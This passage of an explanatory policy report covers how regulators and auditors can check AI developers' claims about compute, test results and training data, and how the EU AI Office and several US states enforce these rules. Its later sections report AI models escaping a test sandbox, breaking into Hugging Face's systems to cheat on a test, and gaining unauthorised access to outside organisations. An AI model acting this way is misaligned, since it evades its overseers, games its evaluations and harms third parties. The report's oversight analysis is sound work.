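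They would begin by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. Executives who face those penalties personally would have good reason to check the numbers themselves. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. No company has yet implemented the whole scheme, so the 6 per cent is a design goal rather than a result.

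The log may be more useful than the published percentages for assigning models to tiers. An auditor who can follow the links between jobs could add up the chip-hours that went into one model, including those used for synthetic data and discarded runs, and then apply whichever counting rules the law uses.

### What has Anthropic disclosed?

Anthropic published some allocation figures in September 2026, two months before this proposal. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

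IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) states that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12 per cent when the company counted only research and development that relied on AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that served both safety and capabilities, and the compute for its safety classifiers. It also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort.

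Dean and Larsen's full-speed example looks quite similar. It gives 4 per cent of all compute to other research and 64 per cent to capabilities research, so other research makes up about 6 per cent of the research total (4 ÷ 68). The definitions don't match exactly, but both exclude mixed work from the smaller category. After the imagined reallocation, other research's share of the research total would rise to 37 per cent.

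Anthropic disclosed much less than the proposal asks for. One week in July may not be typical, particularly if a large training run had just started or finished. The percentages for research don't show how much compute went to customers or stood idle. The financial filing helps a little, but it covers a different period and is in dollars rather than compute.

Anthropic reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. To calculate this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how the company carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade how automated they were. An outside auditor would at least want people to grade a sample of the same tasks.

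Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor these measures, verify safety practices and report incidents. Until then, the allocation figures are self-reported.

### Running the tests again

A test score has one advantage over a compute figure, in that someone else can try to reproduce it. A public body or hired auditor can give the model the same questions or, preferably, new ones of the same kind that it can't have seen in training. Illinois's audit duty from 2028 may increase demand for this work.

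The auditor has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer reports 60 per cent on 200 questions and an auditor measures 52 per cent on 200 similar ones. The 95 per cent margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 9.6 percentage points,

so the 8-point gap proves nothing. With 2,000 questions each, the margin would be about 3 points, and the same gap would call for an explanation. Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer than 2,000 questions, which is one reason to look at the answers as well as the score.

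How much an auditor can check depends mostly on the access the developer provides.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The released product | Repeating tests at the settings customers get |
| A version without safeguards, at its highest settings | Measuring dangerous abilities that the product would refuse to show |
| The probabilities the model gives to each token | Measuring loss on a hidden text |
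| The parameters, or supervised use of the developer's machines | Further training, to see what a determined user could draw out |
| Internal test records | Checking which tests the developer ran and whether it reported them all |

Testing a public model requires no permission, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR test models this way. But testing that begins at release comes too late to affect the release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, so its access depends on their continued goodwill.

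Outsiders can also have good data and still be unsure what it means. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, but Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. A regulator that wants to settle disputes over performance therefore has to fix both the questions and the method of analysis in advance.

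Secure areas on chips might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular test on a particular model and got the result it reported. The developer wouldn't have to give anyone the model, but the proof wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

### Did the model train on this text?

Training data is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Most tests work because training lowers a model's loss on the text it learns from. A publisher that suspects a developer of using its articles can compare the model's loss on them with its loss on similar articles that it can't have seen. If the loss on the publisher's articles is clearly lower, the model may have trained on them.

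Suppose the average loss is 2.10 on the disputed articles and 2.16 on the unseen ones, and that individual articles typically differ from the average by 0.4. For a single article, a gap of 0.06 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. With 1,000 articles in each group, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand comparisons. A large newspaper is therefore much more likely to get a clear result than a poet with one collection.

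Even the newspaper's result may not show that the model trained on its articles. To be sure that the comparison articles are unseen, the publisher will probably choose ones published after the model finished training. Those will mention new people and events, which are harder to predict, so the model's loss on them would be higher even if it had never trained on the older articles. The model may also have learned the older stories from other websites that quoted them. Routine text, such as a football result or a legal notice, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

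The effect of training is also usually small, because a given article may appear only once among trillions of training tokens. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested how well this effect can be detected under unusually good conditions. They trained their own language models, with up to a billion parameters, so they knew which texts each had been trained on. They also trained comparison models to estimate the loss to expect on a text when it was in the training data and when it was not. In realistic settings, their method would correctly pick the training text over one from outside the training data less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Many verdicts on individual texts depended so heavily on randomness in training that they were no better than guesses. A publisher suing a large developer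 would have neither the training data nor the money to build such comparison models.

Stronger evidence comes from a model that reproduces a long passage word for word, which is good evidence that the text was in its training data. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models whose parameters anyone can download for this in 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely, but even the largest models they tested hadn't memorised most books. A model's failure to reproduce a passage is very weak evidence that the text wasn't in the data. The famous books that models memorise are also widely quoted, so the source of the copy may remain unclear.

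Authors can prepare better evidence for future texts. An author could write 100 versions of a sentence that differ only in a few randomly chosen words, publish one and keep the other 99 private. Because the versions are otherwise identical, a model that was not trained on the published one has only a 1 in 100 chance of having its lowest loss on it. Repeating the test with several sentences soon makes the chance of a coincidence negligible. But this doesn't work for books and articles that are already online, and like every test based on loss, it requires token probabilities, which a developer may not provide.

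A regulator with access to the company can use simpler checks, such as searching the training files for the disputed text or comparing the training-content summary with crawler logs and licence agreements. Public documents alone can also reveal discrepancies, such as the two different starting dates OpenAI gave for its data collection.

### A training record that an inspector can replay

A regulator that searches a developer's files could use a verifiable training record to check whether the developer has produced all of them. Ansari describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An inspector picks two successive copies, trains the earlier one on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one. If the developer had used other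 data, the result should not match.

In a later version of the idea, the chips also compute a digital fingerprint of each saved copy and store it with someone the inspector trusts. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes, so the developer can't secretly replace the copy afterwards. Both sides would run the check on a neutral cluster to keep the model and data away from competitors.

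The inspector can replay a random sample of the training run instead of the whole run. Suppose the developer divides training into 1,000 equal stretches and the record is false for 20 of them. Replaying 50 at random would find at least one false stretch almost two times in three. For the dense model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, those 50 stretches would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $3.6 million at Olmo 3's prices. That is expensive for a routine check, but not for a copyright case on the scale of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

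Such a record would also help the inspector check compute, because it would show how much computation each stretch of training took. It would reveal less about synthetic data, unless the model that generated the data had its own record.

Ansari lists proof-of-training as a method that still needs research, since nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure. Developers who didn't keep a record during training also can't create a reliable one afterwards. Olmo 3 is the closest example today, because anyone with enough chips can use its published data and intermediate versions to try to repeat part of the training.

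## Who enforces the rules, and what has happened so far?

An inspector can search a developer's files or replay part of a training run only if the developer agrees or the law compels it. For foundation models in the EU, the European Commission has that legal power and uses it through the AI Office. In the United States, state officials enforce their own state's law. These powers are so new that no fine under the AI Act's rules for models or California's SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

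### What can the Commission do?

For the first year after the duties on model providers began, the Commission could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers, which *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches to articles of the AI Act.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand documents and answers from a provider |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model and demand the access it needs |
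| Corrective measures | 93 | Tell a provider to fix a breach, or to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Fines | 101 | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two ceilings on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The percentage applies above that and the fixed amount below it, so a provider with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15 per cent of its turnover.

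The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Officials can ask for a model's parameters and source code, access to the machines that host it, and the means to change its internal state while they interact with it. They can have at least as much access as the provider's own employees. They can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what they do, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and prepare the model for them. Outside testers who depend on a developer's voluntary cooperation rarely get such terms.

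The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months, but such ties do not automatically disqualify them. A strict ban would leave few candidates, because many people who know how to test leading models have worked for the companies that make them.

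The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### From a missing summary to a fine

Suppose Harbour, the invented company that trained a model on 12 trillion tokens, put the model on the EU market in October 2026 without a training-content summary. The model is new, so Harbour can't use the extra time allowed for older models.

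Anyone can notice the breach, because the summary should be on Harbour's website. A company that builds on the model can report the breach through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The summary exists mainly for authors, but they have no such channel for complaints about models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that anyone can use, but the tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. An author could try that tool or write to the AI Office.

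The AI Office would probably begin by asking Harbour for an explanation. If Harbour didn't answer, the Commission could send another request, after which Harbour would risk a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan also reports that refusing a request is a separate offence. The Commission could therefore fine Harbour without first proving that it had broken the rule on summaries.

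If Harbour does answer and claims that a summary would reveal trade secrets, the Commission could still tell it to publish one. The Commission would not need to evaluate the model, since the model's abilities have no bearing on whether the summary exists. It could legally order Harbour to withdraw the model, but that would be hard to justify over a missing summary, at least until Harbour had refused for a long time.

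If Harbour still didn't publish, the Commission could open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. Harbour would have at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It could read the documents cited in the findings with other companies' secrets blacked out, and its outside lawyers and experts could normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms. The Commission could ignore a late response, but it could also extend the deadline if Harbour asked in time and gave good reasons.

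The Commission would then close the case or impose a fine. With a turnover of €2 billion, Harbour could pay at most €60 million. The fine would probably be much lower for a first breach that the company had corrected, but there is no earlier case to compare it with.

Harbour could still be fined after publishing its summary late. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the period starts when the breach stops. If Harbour published its summary on 1 April 2027, the Commission would have until April 2032. Each new request for information would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission could also reopen a case it had closed on the basis of misleading information.

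A missing summary is easier for the Commission to act on than a vague one. If Harbour published a summary that listed "news and reference sites" where the template asks for domain names, it could argue that it had filled in every field. OpenAI and Google have answered in much this way. The Commission would have to show that categories of website don't satisfy the template, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to contest that at the EU's Court of Justice. Publishers have much more to gain from a ruling on whether categories are enough than from a fine on a company that published nothing.

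### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says the requests, each called a "Simple request for information", weren't as simple as their title suggests. His firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU, so he has dealt with the office directly but also has a commercial interest in compliance work.

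Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described two strands to Euractiv. One concerned safety and went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their computer systems and buildings to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

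The other letters concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted developers that hadn't published a training-content summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright. She didn't give vagueness as a reason, so a company may not have received a letter just because its summary was vague.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, puts the number of companies that received any kind of request at "more than 30". The two accounts are compatible if the developers asked about safety were also asked about copyright, which would fit Mätzler's description that providers of upper-tier models received additional questions.

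The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said they were across the world, and that the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Getting a letter therefore doesn't mean a company is accused of anything, and a company that didn't get one may still be under scrutiny. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a letter.

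None of the questions Virkkunen described was about training compute. The full questionnaire isn't public, so the Commission may have asked about compute in another question. Or it may see little point in asking leading developers for a figure when their models' training compute is clearly above 10^25 FLOP.

AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. More than three months later, no replies or formal investigation had become public. The Commission would normally keep the companies' answers confidential, so the lack of public replies isn't good evidence that they ignored the requests.

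### Is the AI Office large enough?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The figure of 36 may be an older count of the safety team.

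Whether that is enough depends heavily on the task. Checking training-content summaries is quick. The AI Accountability Lab has found about 80 of them, and its researchers split the template into 242 checks. At two minutes per check, one person could grade all 80 in

80 × 242 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 645 hours,

or about 16 working weeks. Staff numbers therefore don't explain why incomplete summaries remain online, although building a legal case takes much longer than grading a form.

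Examining a developer's safety work takes far more people. METR's small team needed 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic. If a similar project took four officials, a unit of 36 could run nine at a time and about 40 a year if it did nothing else. But the same people also have to read safety reports, follow up incidents and prepare their own tests. At half that pace, they could complete about 20 a year, enough to examine each leading developer more than once but not to examine every model in an upper tier that might contain 165 by the end of 2028.

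Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, estimated that about 35 people work on enforcement. She told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That priority seems right for safety, but it would be a poor guide for copyright, where small developers matter too.

The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts to the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

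Political pressure may limit enforcement more than staffing does. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital markets law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that Touzet wants the office to examine are American.

### Enforcement in the three states

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a short report, but the act sets no penalty if it doesn't.

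These penalties are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $5 billion in revenue would face at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue, compared with $150 million under the EU's 3 per cent maximum. Several violations would add up, and a lawsuit can damage a company's reputation, but a large developer could easily afford the penalty itself.

Officials also have few standards to apply. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general therefore has a much clearer case when a document is missing or false, or when a company breaks a promise in its own safety framework. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and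 abroad.

AB 2013, California's training-data law, sets no penalty. The attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither state can enforce its law before then. New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the state's RAISE Act, which sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

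AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a state that doubts a developer's account of its safety work has to investigate for itself.

### Why didn't SB 53 cover the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into the systems that run Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on their test.

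SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake, according to Pho. IT之家 reports second-hand that McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the gap and acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the two models, so outsiders can't confirm that either was below the threshold.

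The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests a different explanation. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and the result is death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and the result is death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

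The hack caused no known deaths or injuries and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, so it could qualify only as the last kind of event. A lawyer could argue that models deceive their developer when they break out of a test environment to cheat. Another could reply that the models exploited a software flaw without misleading anyone, or that the hack didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

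Compute would be decisive only if the hack met the rest of that definition. The state's remark that the hack fell short of the reporting threshold doesn't settle this, since it could refer to harm or to compute. On this evidence, McCandlish's reported claim is possible but unproven, and lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 wouldn't by itself have made the hack reportable. Legislators who want such events reported would also have to drop the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. New York copied most of California's definitions, so its law probably wouldn't cover a similar hack either.

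The compute threshold may matter more for Anthropic's incidents. According to The Star, the company said in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Since most of this year's Claude models are below the threshold, there is a fair chance the models involved weren't frontier models under California law.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier report that Euractiv links to. The notice may not have been prompt, though. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

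### Investigations and allegations in California

California is investigating OpenAI despite the gap in SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry in September, after the hack, and about a month later subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* connects the subpoena to a series of incidents. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that Bonta has found a breach, but the state may learn more from it than it would have from an incident report under SB 53. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

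OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The hack is reason enough to change its position, but OpenAI could also afford stricter rules more easily than a smaller competitor could.

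The most direct public allegation of a breach came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and then released its Astra models without them. OpenAI is unlikely to be able to argue that GPT-6 Astra falls below California's compute threshold, since Epoch AI's compute estimate for the model is far above it. The dispute is likely to depend on exactly what OpenAI promised, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

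The Midas Project could make its case from public documents alone, since anyone can compare a company's published promises with what it later publishes. It could not have told from those documents whether OpenAI had kept the assessments private or had not done them. Bonta could demand that information in an investigation. From 2028, an auditor under the Illinois law might find it in a routine annual audit, if the audit covers unpublished assessments.
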